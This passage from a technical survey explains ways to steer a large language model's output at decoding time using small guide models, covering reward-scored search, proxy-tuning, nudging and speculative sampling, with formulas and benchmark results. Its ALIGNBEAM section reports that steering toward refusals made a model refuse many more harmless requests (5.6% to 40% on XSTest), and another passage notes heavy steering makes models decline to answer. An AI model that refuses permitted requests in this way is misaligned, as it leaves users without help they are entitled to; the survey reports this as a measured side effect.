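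| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries. In the dialogue task, where the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the strong model, the gain over ARGS was only 0.09, and each method's score had a standard error of about 0.19. GPT-4 preferred the new method in 49% of those comparisons, preferred ARGS in 40%, and called 11% ties. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, did far better on both tasks with a 7-billion-parameter strong model, and GPT-4 also preferred its responses. But it adds 900% to the computation for plain generation, while scoring ten candidates per token with the small reward model added 47% in the dialogue task.

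Controlled Decoding did worse than ARGS on all three tasks, but Hu and colleagues' value models did much better than ARGS. The two papers differ in their models, their training data and the quality of the reward model that supplied the targets, so the ranking of these methods probably depends on how well each scorer was trained.

### Scoring every next token at once

GenARM (2024) avoids running the scorer once per candidate. Its reward model has the form of a language model. It takes the prompt and the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. The logarithm of each probability is that token's reward. Training adds up the token rewards over each complete response and fits the totals to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

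GenARM's training uses only complete responses, but it leaves less room for arbitrary fragment scores. A fragment's probability must equal the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it, so the scores of complete responses determine the scores of fragments. The sum includes every possible completion, even those the strong model is very unlikely to write. Like implicit rewards, GenARM's scores come from token probabilities, so they probably share the weakness on new wording that Razin and colleagues found in those rewards.

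### Six versions of the implicit reward

The token scores from the two small models can be added up in different ways. Qiu and colleagues tried six formulas in the same tree search, with responses of up to 384 tokens, and had GPT-4 compare the results with best-of-N. In these formulas, t and u are the probabilities that the tuned and untuned models give to the k-th token, and K is the number of tokens so far.

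| Score | Formula | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain implicit reward | Σ log(t/u) | 61.5% |
| Weighted by position | Σ (1/k) · log(t/u) | 62.1% |
| Exponentially decaying weight | Σ 0.95^k · log(t/u) | 57.0% |
| Divided by length | (1/K) · Σ log(t/u) | 59.1% |
| Tuned model only | Σ log t | 21.7% |
| Tuned model only, divided by length | (1/K) · Σ log t | 22.0% |

The only clear result is that the untuned model is essential. Without it, the score favours text that is probable for any reason, including bland and repetitive text, and the search does much worse than best-of-N. This is not evidence against GenARM, which trains its model so that the log-probability alone represents preference, whereas DPO trains the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's.

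Qiu and colleagues recommend weighting by position, but the first four win rates have standard errors of nearly 3 points, which is too large to rank those methods. Dividing by length should barely matter here, because each round of the search adds the same number of tokens to every candidate, and dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. The order can change only when some responses end early.

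Summing and averaging the per-token scores can give different rankings when a search compares fragments of different lengths, for example because it cuts at sentence boundaries. A 20-token fragment that averages −0.10 per token has a total of −2.0, while a 40-token fragment that averages −0.08 has a total of −3.2, so the first has the higher sum but the second has the higher average. The sum would be correct for an optimally tuned pair, because it equals the change in value at any length, but with a real pair small errors in the same direction add up over a long text. Dividing by length limits this, but it also penalises a long fragment with a larger total gain.

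Position weights change the comparison even between fragments of equal length. With weights of 1/k, the first ten tokens of a 96-token fragment carry 57% of the total weight, so the score depends mostly on the opening. The exponential weights fall to 1% by the 90th token. Later in the search, a candidate's score therefore depends almost entirely on text it shares with other candidates from the same branch, and the search will tend to keep that whole branch.

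The best evidence for weighting comes from complete responses, whose lengths vary. Qiu and colleagues used implicit rewards instead of a reward model to choose among 128 finished responses. With one pair of models, selection by the plain sum won 65% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-N at a limit of 192 tokens but 39% at 768. Selection by the weighted sum fell from 59% to 53%. With a second tuned model, both methods fell from about 61% to 55%, so the benefit of weighting depends on the pair of models.

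### What each scorer requires

| Scorer | What the user must have | Training | Runs to score k candidate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model (ARGS, CARDS) | A reward model | None | k |
| Value function (Controlled Decoding) | A reward model and responses from the strong model | Once per strong model | k |
| Reward model trained on fragments | Preference pairs | Once | k |
| Token-level reward model (GenARM) | Preference pairs | Once | 1 |
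| Tuned and untuned pair | Both versions of a small model | None | 2, one per model |

A user who can't train anything can use an existing reward model or an existing pair of small models. The reward model is safer if the search can wait for the end of a sentence, and the pair is better if the search has to score fragments that stop at arbitrary points. A user with preference data can train a scorer for fragments with fairly little compute. Rashid and colleagues needed about two hours on four GPUs for the summarisation task, and generating more than about 1.5 fragment pairs per original preference pair helped little. The resulting scorer works with any strong model, as GenARM's does. A value function is worth the extra effort mainly when the user expects to keep the same strong model for a long time.

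## Adjusting the large model's next-token probabilities

One run of each small model in a tuned and untuned pair scores every token in the vocabulary. A program can therefore correct the strong model's whole next-token distribution before it draws a token, without any search. With S, t and u again standing for the strong, tuned and untuned models, the program computes for every token

log S(token) + (1/β) · (log t(token) − log u(token))

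and then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as multiplying S's probability by (t/u)^(1/β).

Suppose the strong model gives "hate" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.3 and "love" 0.2. In the small model, tuning has cut the probability of "hate" to a quarter of its original value, left that of "like" unchanged and doubled that of "love", so the ratios t/u are 0.25, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying the strong model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.125, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 0.825, gives final probabilities of about 0.15, 0.36 and 0.48.

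| Steering | "hate" | "like" | "love" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

Here β is relative to the KL penalty used to tune the small model. Setting β = 1 leaves every ratio as it is, β = 0.5 squares it, and β = 2 takes its square root. As β grows, the next-token probabilities approach the strong model's own. As β approaches zero, the probability of the token with the largest ratio approaches 1, however improbable that token is under the strong model.

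### From toxic comments to preference tuning

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the formula to make GPT-2 less toxic before preference-tuned chatbots existed. It fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million harmless internet comments (the expert) and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the anti-expert), then added the difference between their scores to those of GPT-2 Large at a strength equivalent to β = 0.5. Without steering, GPT-2 Large had a 52% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a harmless prompt. Steering cut this to 13% with fine-tuned models as large as the base model and to 12% with the smallest ones, although the smallest made the text somewhat less fluent. Sampling from the harmless expert alone still gave 46%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. About 650 toxic comments were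 enough to match the strongest earlier method.

DExperts uses a model of bad text as its anti-expert. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) replaced this anti-expert with the untuned version of the expert. This makes the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities the implicit reward and connects the formula to the KL-penalised objective. They called the method emulated fine-tuning and used it at β = 1, so there was no steering strength to choose.

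The researchers mainly wanted to know which abilities come from pretraining and which come from tuning. Steering a large untuned model with a pair of small models gained nearly 70% of the difference in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one, averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the tuned model. GPT-4 graded both qualities. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any factual error, but when the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

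*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula at about the same time. On standard benchmarks, the formula recovered most of the gain from tuning the large model directly. Steering the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 7-billion-parameter pair raised its accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 23.0% for the tuned small model alone.

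On code, the steered large model usually didn't outperform the small tuned model alone. A 7-billion-parameter code model solved 53.6% of the problems in one benchmark, but the 70-billion-parameter model steered by it solved only 50.6%. Rearranging the formula as t · (S/u) suggests why. The output is the small tuned model's distribution, adjusted by whatever the strong model learned from its greater size. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialised in a domain.

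Steering changed the most probable next token at between 13.5% and 24.6% of positions, depending on the task, and most often near the start of a response. On questions that invite a common misconception, the words whose probability rose most included "Additionally", "several" and "common", as in "is a common myth". In worked arithmetic, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. These results fit the view that tuning mostly teaches style and how to lay out reasoning, which a small model can learn too.

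As Liu and colleagues strengthened the steering by lowering β from 5 to 0.5, answers to those questions became steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at β = 2.5 and then fell. They suggest that heavy steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

### Why this only approximates a fine-tuned large model

The formula for reweighting complete responses divides by a single constant, Z, for each prompt. Mixing token by token instead rescales the probabilities at every step, which Mitchell and colleagues call an approximation.

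An example shows what the approximation loses. Suppose the strong model starts with opening A or opening B equally often, and finishes A well 90% of the time but B only 10%. The untuned small model finishes either opening well half the time, and tuning raises this to 80%. With β = 1, a good ending therefore has a ratio of 1.6 and a bad one 0.4. Both openings have a ratio of 1 because the small model does equally well after either.

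Mixing therefore leaves the choice of opening at 50:50. It improves the endings, to 97% good after A and 31% after B, which makes 64% overall. Now weight the four complete responses instead:

| Response | Strong model | Ratio | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, good ending | 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| A, bad ending | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| B, good ending | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| B, bad ending | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

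The products happen to sum to one. Under the exact target, the model chooses A 74% of the time and ends well 80% of the time. Before rescaling, the second-step products sum to 1.48 after A and 0.52 after B. The larger sum after A indicates that A is the better opening for this strong model, but the sums are computed only after the opening has been chosen, and rescaling then discards the difference between them. A search that extends both openings before choosing between them can recover part of the loss.

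If the strong model S is the same as the untuned small model u and β is 1, these sums all equal 1, and mixing reproduces the tuned small model exactly. The approximation becomes a problem when S and u assign different probabilities to the ways a response could continue, which is likely when S is ten times the size of u. Even without the approximation, the method assumes that tuning shifts small and large models in the same way.

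A separate problem is that ratios of very small probabilities are unreliable. If the untuned small model gives a token a probability of one in a million and its tuned version gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, but neither probability is likely to be accurate. DExperts handled this by discarding the base model's improbable tokens before mixing. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the strong model's adjustment, S/u, for tokens that the tuned small model found improbable. Factual errors per response fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with a mild cutoff but rose to about 0.35 with stricter ones, and helpfulness barely changed. They report a modest improvement, but the differences could easily be noise.

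### Full probabilities, one vocabulary and three models

The formula needs the strong model's probability for every token, but companies that rent out models have often returned only a few. DExperts worked with the top 100 tokens from GPT-3 Ada and cut the chance of toxic text from 52% to 11%. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5, its interface returned only five log-probabilities and couldn't continue a partly written response. This limited them to one-token answers, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. Training a small model on news articles raised its own accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and steering GPT-3.5 with the versions from before and after training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The articles came from searches for the test questions, so a small model trained on ordinary news might have helped less.

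All three models must also divide text into the same tokens. A search can avoid this requirement by retokenizing existing text for the pair, but mixing has to combine the models' probabilities for each possible next token before one is chosen. In practice, the pair therefore usually comes from the same model family as the strong model.

All three models run for every token. Liu and colleagues tested the method with two small models of 7 billion parameters each, running the three models one after another on the same hardware. Generation took about 2.4 times as long as with a directly tuned model when the large model had 13 billion parameters, and 1.5 times as long when it had 70 billion. A trial version that ran the models in parallel on three processors was about as fast as a single tuned model.

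Mitchell and colleagues reduced the generation time with speculative decoding. The tuned small model writes a block of several tokens, the two untuned models each check the whole block in one run, and the program keeps the tokens before the first one that the mixture would have chosen differently. On questions from a Reddit forum, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The large tuned model alone ran at 9.3 tokens per second. The method works because the mixture and the tuned small model agree closely on most tokens.

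### Translating between vocabularies

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, remove the shared-vocabulary requirement for a narrower purpose, restoring a model's refusals of harmful requests. Training a model on medicine or finance often weakens these, and a safe model from the same family may not be available. At each step, their program takes the guide's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text and encodes that text in the strong model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, its new probability is

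α · (guide's probability) + (1 − α) · (strong model's probability)

before rescaling, with α = 0.5 by default. Between models from different families, about 12% of the guide's tokens become several tokens in the other vocabulary, and the default version drops them.

This method averages two distributions without subtracting an untuned model, so the output reflects the guide's knowledge and mistakes as well as its preferences. An equal average also can't lower the probability of "hate" in the earlier example below 0.25 if the word is among the guide's 50 candidates, whereas a ratio can bring it close to zero. Any word outside those 50 gets zero probability, even if the strong model assigns it a high one.

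Using the guide for only a few tokens limits the damage. The program starts three responses, combines the guide's and the strong model's predictions for the first six tokens of each, and lets the strong model finish them alone. A small judge model then picks the safest response. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct guided five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their average refusal rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. Four of the five had a different vocabulary from the guide. One mathematics model needed 20 combined tokens, because after six it would refuse and then answer anyway. On longer prompts that disguise the harmful request, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

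Steering also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to detect exaggerated caution, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.6% before steering and 40.0% after. Generation took about five times as long with steering, or twice as long with a single response and no judge.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from translating probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned guide still produced roughly half of the improvement. Chawla and colleagues also tried forcing each response to begin with a fixed opening. The model then refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% under their method, and refused only slightly more harmless requests. The translation step does show that probabilities can be mixed across different vocabularies, but refusal is easy to transfer because the first few words largely determine whether a response refuses.

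### Steering only some of the tokens

Adjusting six tokens isn't enough to satisfy most preferences. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning only to the start of a response, the untuned model tended to fall back into endless repetition. To intervene less often, a program needs a way to find the right positions throughout the text.

Hu and colleagues steer the strong model only when it is uncertain about the next token. At each step, their program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, usually around 1.0, the guide reweights the ten most probable tokens. The guide is a value model they trained, not a pair of tuned and untuned models. Quality usually peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. A separate reward model and GPT-4o scored responses to AlpacaEval's general instructions, and the table shows both sets of scores, with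 GPT-4o's on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Strong model | Judge | No steering | Every token | Selected tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward model | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4o | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reward model | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

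Steering fewer tokens helped the two Qwen models and made little difference to Llama. On harmful requests, however, all three got slightly higher reward-model scores when every token was steered. A program can probably skip many positions with little or no loss of quality, and skipping them sometimes improves the text. One reason may be that the guide's scores contain errors, which do most harm where the strong model already gave a good token a high probability. Consistent with this, raising the guide's strength often reduced quality when it acted on every token, but selective steering tolerated higher strengths.

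Choosing positions at random worked worse than choosing them by entropy. Steering only the first tokens was competitive for safety when the program intervened rarely, but it soon stopped improving and did poorly on helpfulness. High-entropy positions cluster near the start of responses to harmful requests and are spread more evenly through ordinary answers. This helps explain why ALIGNBEAM's short prefix works for refusals.

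Scoring ten candidates at only 20% of positions reduces a value model's average from ten runs per token to two. Hu and colleagues also used a 4-billion-parameter value model to guide Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the best share of tokens to steer was often even lower. They didn't test a tuned and untuned pair, but proxy-tuning changed the most probable token at no more than a quarter of positions, so a pair could probably skip many positions too.

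## Letting a small model write part of the response

A guide can also write some of the text itself. A language model continues whatever text it receives, including text from another model, so a few words from a small tuned model can change what a large untuned model writes after them.

### Drafting the opening

In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) let a small model write the opening of a response and a large one finish it. The idea came from an experiment on over 700 prompts, each paired with a well-aligned response. They kept the first 100 tokens of each response, had an untuned large model write nine alternative openings, and compared the full responses it produced from all ten. The aligned openings tended to lead to responses that a reward model scored highly, but the large model was unlikely to choose them because it gave them only middling probabilities compared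 with its own.

In their method, weak-to-strong decoding, the small model drafts up to 512 tokens. The strong model then reads the draft in a single run, which yields the probability S it would have given each drafted token. The program looks for the first position i where the geometric mean of the last six probabilities reaches 0.8:

(S(token i−5) · … · S(token i))^(1/6) ≥ 0.8

It keeps the draft up to that point, discards the rest, and lets the strong model continue. Averaging over six tokens prevents one predictable word from triggering the switch. The rule is fairly strict, since a single token with a probability below 0.26 keeps the mean under 0.8 even if the other five are certain. In 57 of 100 sampled responses, the switch came when the draft was well into a detailed answer.

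The draft model, Pilot-3B, is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with DPO on about 31,000 prompts. Several tuned models, including one with 70 billion parameters, wrote the responses, and a reward model labelled the preferred ones. The method therefore still needs preference training, but only for a small model.

With the untuned Llama-3.1-70B as the strong model, the results were:

| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | TruthfulQA overall score | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate |
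| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 58.1% | 45.9% | 2.5% |
| ARGS | 38.3% | 49.1% | 3.5% |
| CARDS | 65.3% | 50.1% | 2.3% |
| Best-of-N | 65.5% | 65.2% | 5.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 84.2% | 76.5% | 9.8% |
| Weak-to-strong decoding | 97.1% | 85.4% | 23.7% |

The gains are large, but it is unclear how much the strong model contributed to them. The comparison does not include Pilot-3B answering alone. On HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA, responses had the same 512-token limit as the draft, so Pilot-3B could have written some of them entirely. Scores on AlpacaEval also rose when Song and colleagues made the switching rule stricter, which gives the draft model more of the text. But the strong model does matter, because the gain on AlpacaEval grew as they replaced a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters.

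In mathematics, the model that continues the draft clearly determines the result. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, Pilot-3B solved 77.3% and the untuned Gemma-2-2B solved 33.6%. When Pilot-3B drafted for Gemma-2-2B, the score was only 39.1%, because the switch comes early on such problems and Gemma does most of the calculation. The early switch protects a strong model from a drafting model that is bad at arithmetic. Llama-3.1-70B scored 82.3% without a draft and 82.5% with one, even though preference training had lowered the small model's own scores in mathematics and code.

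On 20 prompts, weak-to-strong decoding took 0.84 to 1.03 times as long per token as the strong model alone. Best-of-N also has a ratio of about 1, even though it generates several complete responses, so this measurement evidently doesn't capture total computation. Weak-to-strong decoding should still require little extra computation, because the small model generates its tokens quickly and the strong model processes them all at once.

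### Supplying a word where the strong model is unsure

A good opening may not be enough for a long response. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets the small model intervene throughout. The paper compares untuned models with their tuned versions to find positions where the tuned model's most probable token wasn't among the untuned model's top three. The untuned model was usually uncertain at these positions. Its top token had a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of them, compared with only 11% of all positions.

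Nudging uses this uncertainty to determine when the small model contributes. The strong model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The program then inserts one word from the small tuned model, and the strong model continues. Inserting a whole word, up to the next space, lets models with different vocabularies work together. The small model also determines when the response ends. At each intervention it generates a few tokens ahead, and if its response ends within them, the program adds those tokens and stops.

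In one example, Llama-2-70B gave a wrong answer to a word problem without showing its working. When the small model inserted "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" later, the large model reasoned step by step to the correct answer. Most inserted words are similar, such as greetings, list numbers and transitions.

Fei and colleagues tested this on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with instructions but no worked examples:

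| Strong model | Guide | Strong model alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Tuned strong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo-7B | OLMo-1B-it | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The untuned models scored low partly because they failed to follow the instructions. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems here, but Song and colleagues measured 82.6% for the same model with four worked examples in the prompt. Nudging reached 74.6% without examples, so it mostly brings out an ability the model already has, which is useful but different from learning what people prefer. On open-ended requests, which come closer to preferences, nudging with Llama-2 averaged 4.24 out of 5 in GPT-4o's ratings, while a prompt with three examples averaged 4.39. The two methods scored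 nearly the same with the other two strong models.

The small model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens, and generation took about 15% longer than with Llama-2-70B alone. Fei and colleagues also report that nudging ran 18.6 times as fast as proxy-tuning. The real gap is probably much smaller, because they ran both methods through calls that reprocessed the text each time, and proxy-tuning's developers measured a modest slowdown.

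Using a larger strong model improved results far more than using a larger Gemma guide, which was hardly better than the smallest one. Guides also worked with strong models from other families. Llama-2-7B-chat raised Gemma-2-27B's score on GSM8K to 65.3%, compared with 48.5% for the tuned Llama-2-70B and 74.6% for Gemma-2-27B with a Gemma guide.

### When the guide makes answers worse

Nudging inserts the small model's word whether or not that model can predict what should come next. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested the method with nine pairs of newer models on six benchmarks and found that it often reduced performance. Qwen3-1.7B made Qwen3-8B-Base worse on every benchmark.

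Whether small guide models helped Llama-3.1-8B depended on the task. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, it scored 58% by itself, 51% with a small Llama as its guide, 48% with Qwen, and 45% with Gemma. The guides alone scored between 46% and 50%, so they lowered the better model's accuracy toward their own. On GSM8K, the same three guides raised its score from 11% to 58%, 27%, and 59%, respectively.

Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse, particularly when it supplied over 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the positions where the strong model is uncertain are often hard for the guide too. A wrong word there makes the following text harder to predict, which triggers more interventions. But limiting interventions to 15% of tokens lowered GSM8K scores by 2 to 9 percentage points for all four pairs they tried, because the limit blocks good suggestions as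 well as bad ones. A high intervention rate is better used as a warning that a pair may do poorly, since a user can measure it on a few prompts before adopting the pair.

Their alternative, BlendIn, weighs the two models by confidence. When the strong model's highest probability, s, is below 0.4, the program takes the guide's highest probability, g, and computes

α = g/(s + g) + 0.1 · (strong model's probability for the guide's top token)

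capped at 1. It then averages the two distributions, giving the guide a weight of α and the strong model 1 − α, and chooses the most probable token. Suppose s is 0.35 and g is 0.20, and each model gives the other's favourite a probability of 0.05. Then α is about 0.37. The guide's favourite gets about 0.11 and the strong model's gets 0.24, so the strong model keeps its own word. If g were 0.60, the guide's word would win.

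This rule filters out hesitant guides but not confidently wrong ones, because when neither model gives the other's favourite any probability, it picks the word of the more confident model. The measured benefit is also small. BlendIn gained up to 5 points over nudging on samples of 100 questions, but only 0 to 2 points on the full test sets, mostly well within the margin of error. The paper also gives two different results, 29% and 12%, for Qwen guiding Llama at the default settings on the full GSM8K test.

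*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that changes the strong model's distribution only when the guide is highly confident and intervention is clearly needed. Gan and colleagues had tried a simpler filter, which accepted a word from the guide only if it was among the strong model's top candidates and the guide was the more confident model. This filter lowered the Llama pair's GSM8K score from 58% to 45%. Requiring agreement between the models may remove the words that nudging is meant to supply, so a stricter rule depends on a good test of when help is needed.

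### Speculative sampling

In the methods so far, the strong model either accepts the small model's text or has no say in it. Speculative sampling, a version of the speculative decoding that Mitchell and colleagues used for speed, gives it an exact way to check each drafted token. It works as follows:

1. A small draft model writes several tokens, sampling each from its own distribution d.
2. The strong model reads them all in one run, which gives its own distribution S at every position.
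3. Going from left to right, the program accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, S(token)/d(token)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, max(0, S − d), rescaled to sum to one.
5. If it accepts every token, it draws one more from S.

Suppose the draft model gives "like" a probability of 0.6 and "love" 0.4, while the strong model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program always accepts "love" but accepts "like" only half the time. Accepted drafts therefore produce "like" with probability 0.3 and "love" with probability 0.4. The program rejects the draft with the remaining probability of 0.3 and then samples from the leftover distribution, which contains only "love". The totals are 0.3 for "like" and 0.7 for "love", the same as the strong model's probabilities.

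The draft model affects only the speed, so tuning it toward people's preferences doesn't improve the output and makes the draft less like the strong model's text. In one test, preference training cut the share of accepted tokens from 33% to 8% for a 125-million-parameter draft model. Fine-tuning the strong model also makes an existing draft model a poor match, according to *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026).

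### Changing the acceptance rule to steer the output

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, keep the draft-and-check procedure but change what it samples from. Write t for the tuned draft model and u for the same model before preference training. The tuned model writes the draft, but the program accepts each token with probability

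min(1, S(token)/u(token))

The test compares the strong model with the untuned draft model, so it doesn't penalise a token for being made more likely by tuning. After a rejection, the program draws the replacement from max(0, t · (S/u − 1)), again rescaled. If every token passes, the program drafts the next block without drawing an extra token from S.

The method is meant to sample from t · S/u, the same product that proxy-tuning computes at β = 1. A token is drawn and accepted with probability min(t, t · S/u), and the replacements for rejected tokens are meant to supply the remaining probability. This works exactly if t · S/u sums to one over the vocabulary. The proof assumes it does, but with real models it generally doesn't.

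Consider again a strong model that gives "hate" 0.5, "like" 0.3 and "love" 0.2. Suppose tuning changed the draft model's probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Token | t · S/u | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Output | Rescaled t · S/u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "hate" | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "like" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| "love" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

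The products sum to 0.825. The program rejects 20% of drafts. All the rejected drafts are "love", and every replacement is "hate". The output still contains less "hate" than the strong model's 50%, but twice as much as the product formula gives.

The theorem has two other weak points. Li and colleagues claim that the method reproduces the RLHF solution for complete responses, but their proof covers a single token, and even exact token-by-token mixing only approximates that solution. The proof also assumes that the tuned draft model is the ideal tuned version of u for the true reward, which they acknowledge is hard to verify. In their tests, preference training lowered the average reward of responses from two of the three draft models.

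They tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The draft models had 125 to 500 million parameters, and the baselines used reward models of the same size. The table gives the average reward and, in parentheses, the seconds per response:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 5.63 (6.5) | 3.21 (5.5) | 3.13 (9.5) |
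| Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 (7.6) | 2.00 (3.1) | 3.85 (14.9) |
| Best-of-10 or best-of-5 | 6.37 (58.0) | 3.28 (22.7) | 3.49 (69.4) |
| CARDS | 6.41 (45.7) | 2.93 (12.9) | 3.35 (50.1) |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 (10.7) | 3.88 (7.8) | 4.06 (13.6) |

The new method was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-N, which used N = 10 with Llama and N = 5 with the OPT models. It had the highest reward with both OPT models but not with Llama. Speculative sampling made steering faster here, but the method was still slower than generating one response without steering.

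Ordinary speculative sampling should leave the strong model's distribution unchanged, so its reward in the second row should match the first row apart from sampling noise. Instead, it was 1.21 lower with OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher with OPT-13B. These differences are about as large as the new method's gains of 0.51, 0.67 and 0.93. The results come from a single run, and noise or an implementation flaw could account for much of the improvement.

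Li and colleagues also compared their score of 6.14 on Llama-3-8B with the scores of versions of the model trained by DPO (4.85) and by reinforcement learning (5.62). The untuned model scored 5.63, higher than both, so the two trained models are poor stand-ins for the RLHF solution on this test.

### Drafting whole steps and choosing among them

Geuter and colleagues also use a small draft model, but take the preferences from a separate reward model. Their method, guided speculative inference, builds on soft best-of-n, which draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of always returning the top-scoring one. With enough candidates from the strong model, the distribution of the chosen responses approaches the reweighted distribution that RLHF is meant to produce.

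Drafts from a small model d would approximate the wrong distribution, so the method corrects each candidate's reward:

corrected reward = r + β · log(S(candidate)/d(candidate))

A candidate's reward rises if the strong model assigns it a higher probability than the draft model did, and falls if the strong model assigns it a lower one. The experiments use β = 0.05. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 0.9 and a log-ratio of −4, while another has a reward of 0.8 and a log-ratio of +1. Their corrected rewards are 0.70 and 0.85, and the program picks the second 95% of the time.

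It does this once per reasoning step, where a step ends at a blank line. The draft model writes n versions of the next step, the strong model processes them to provide S, and a reward model trained to judge partial solutions provides r. The program keeps the chosen version if its corrected reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the strong model writes n new versions, and the program applies soft best-of-n to those.

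The proof requires the draft model to give some probability to everything the strong model might write, and it requires the ratio S/d to be bounded. Under these conditions, the output without the fallback to the strong model approaches the RLHF distribution as n grows. The bound on n is far from practical. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, it contains a factor of e^40, so guaranteeing a divergence of at most one nat could take more than 10^17 drafts. Fewer may be enough, and the experiments used at most 256. With the fallback, Geuter and colleagues prove only that the expected true reward converges.

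All the experiments used mathematics and science questions with known answers, not preferences. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone and approached the accuracy of soft best-of-n with the strong model, sometimes surpassing it. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 16, it completed 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-n with the strong model, at a relative loss of 3% in accuracy. It needed slightly more steps per problem, so the largest saving in total time was 28%. It kept the small model's step 77% to 92% of the time, but sometimes rejected a correct step because the strong model would have worded it very differently.

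The reward model had 7 billion parameters, far more than either draft model, and took up a significant share of the running time. Adapting the method to preferences would require a reward model that can judge an unfinished chat response, and chat responses don't divide into steps as neatly as calculations do.

### Access to the strong model and control over the content

| Method | What the strong model must expose | Which model decides the content |
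| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong decoding | The probability of each drafted token | The guide writes the opening, and the strong model writes the rest |
| Nudging | The probability of its own top token | The strong model writes about 90%, and the guide supplies words where it is unsure |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | The probability of each drafted token, and the full distribution after a rejection | The tuned draft model proposes every token, and the strong model can cause a rejection |
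| Guided speculative inference | The probability of each drafted step | The draft model writes most steps, and the reward model and the strong model's probabilities select among them |

All four also require a strong model that can continue a partly written response, which some commercial interfaces don't allow. Beyond that, Nudging has the fewest requirements and reward-shifted speculative sampling has the most, since its draft and strong models must share a vocabulary and the untuned draft model must also run.

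## Beam search and pruned trees over chunks of text

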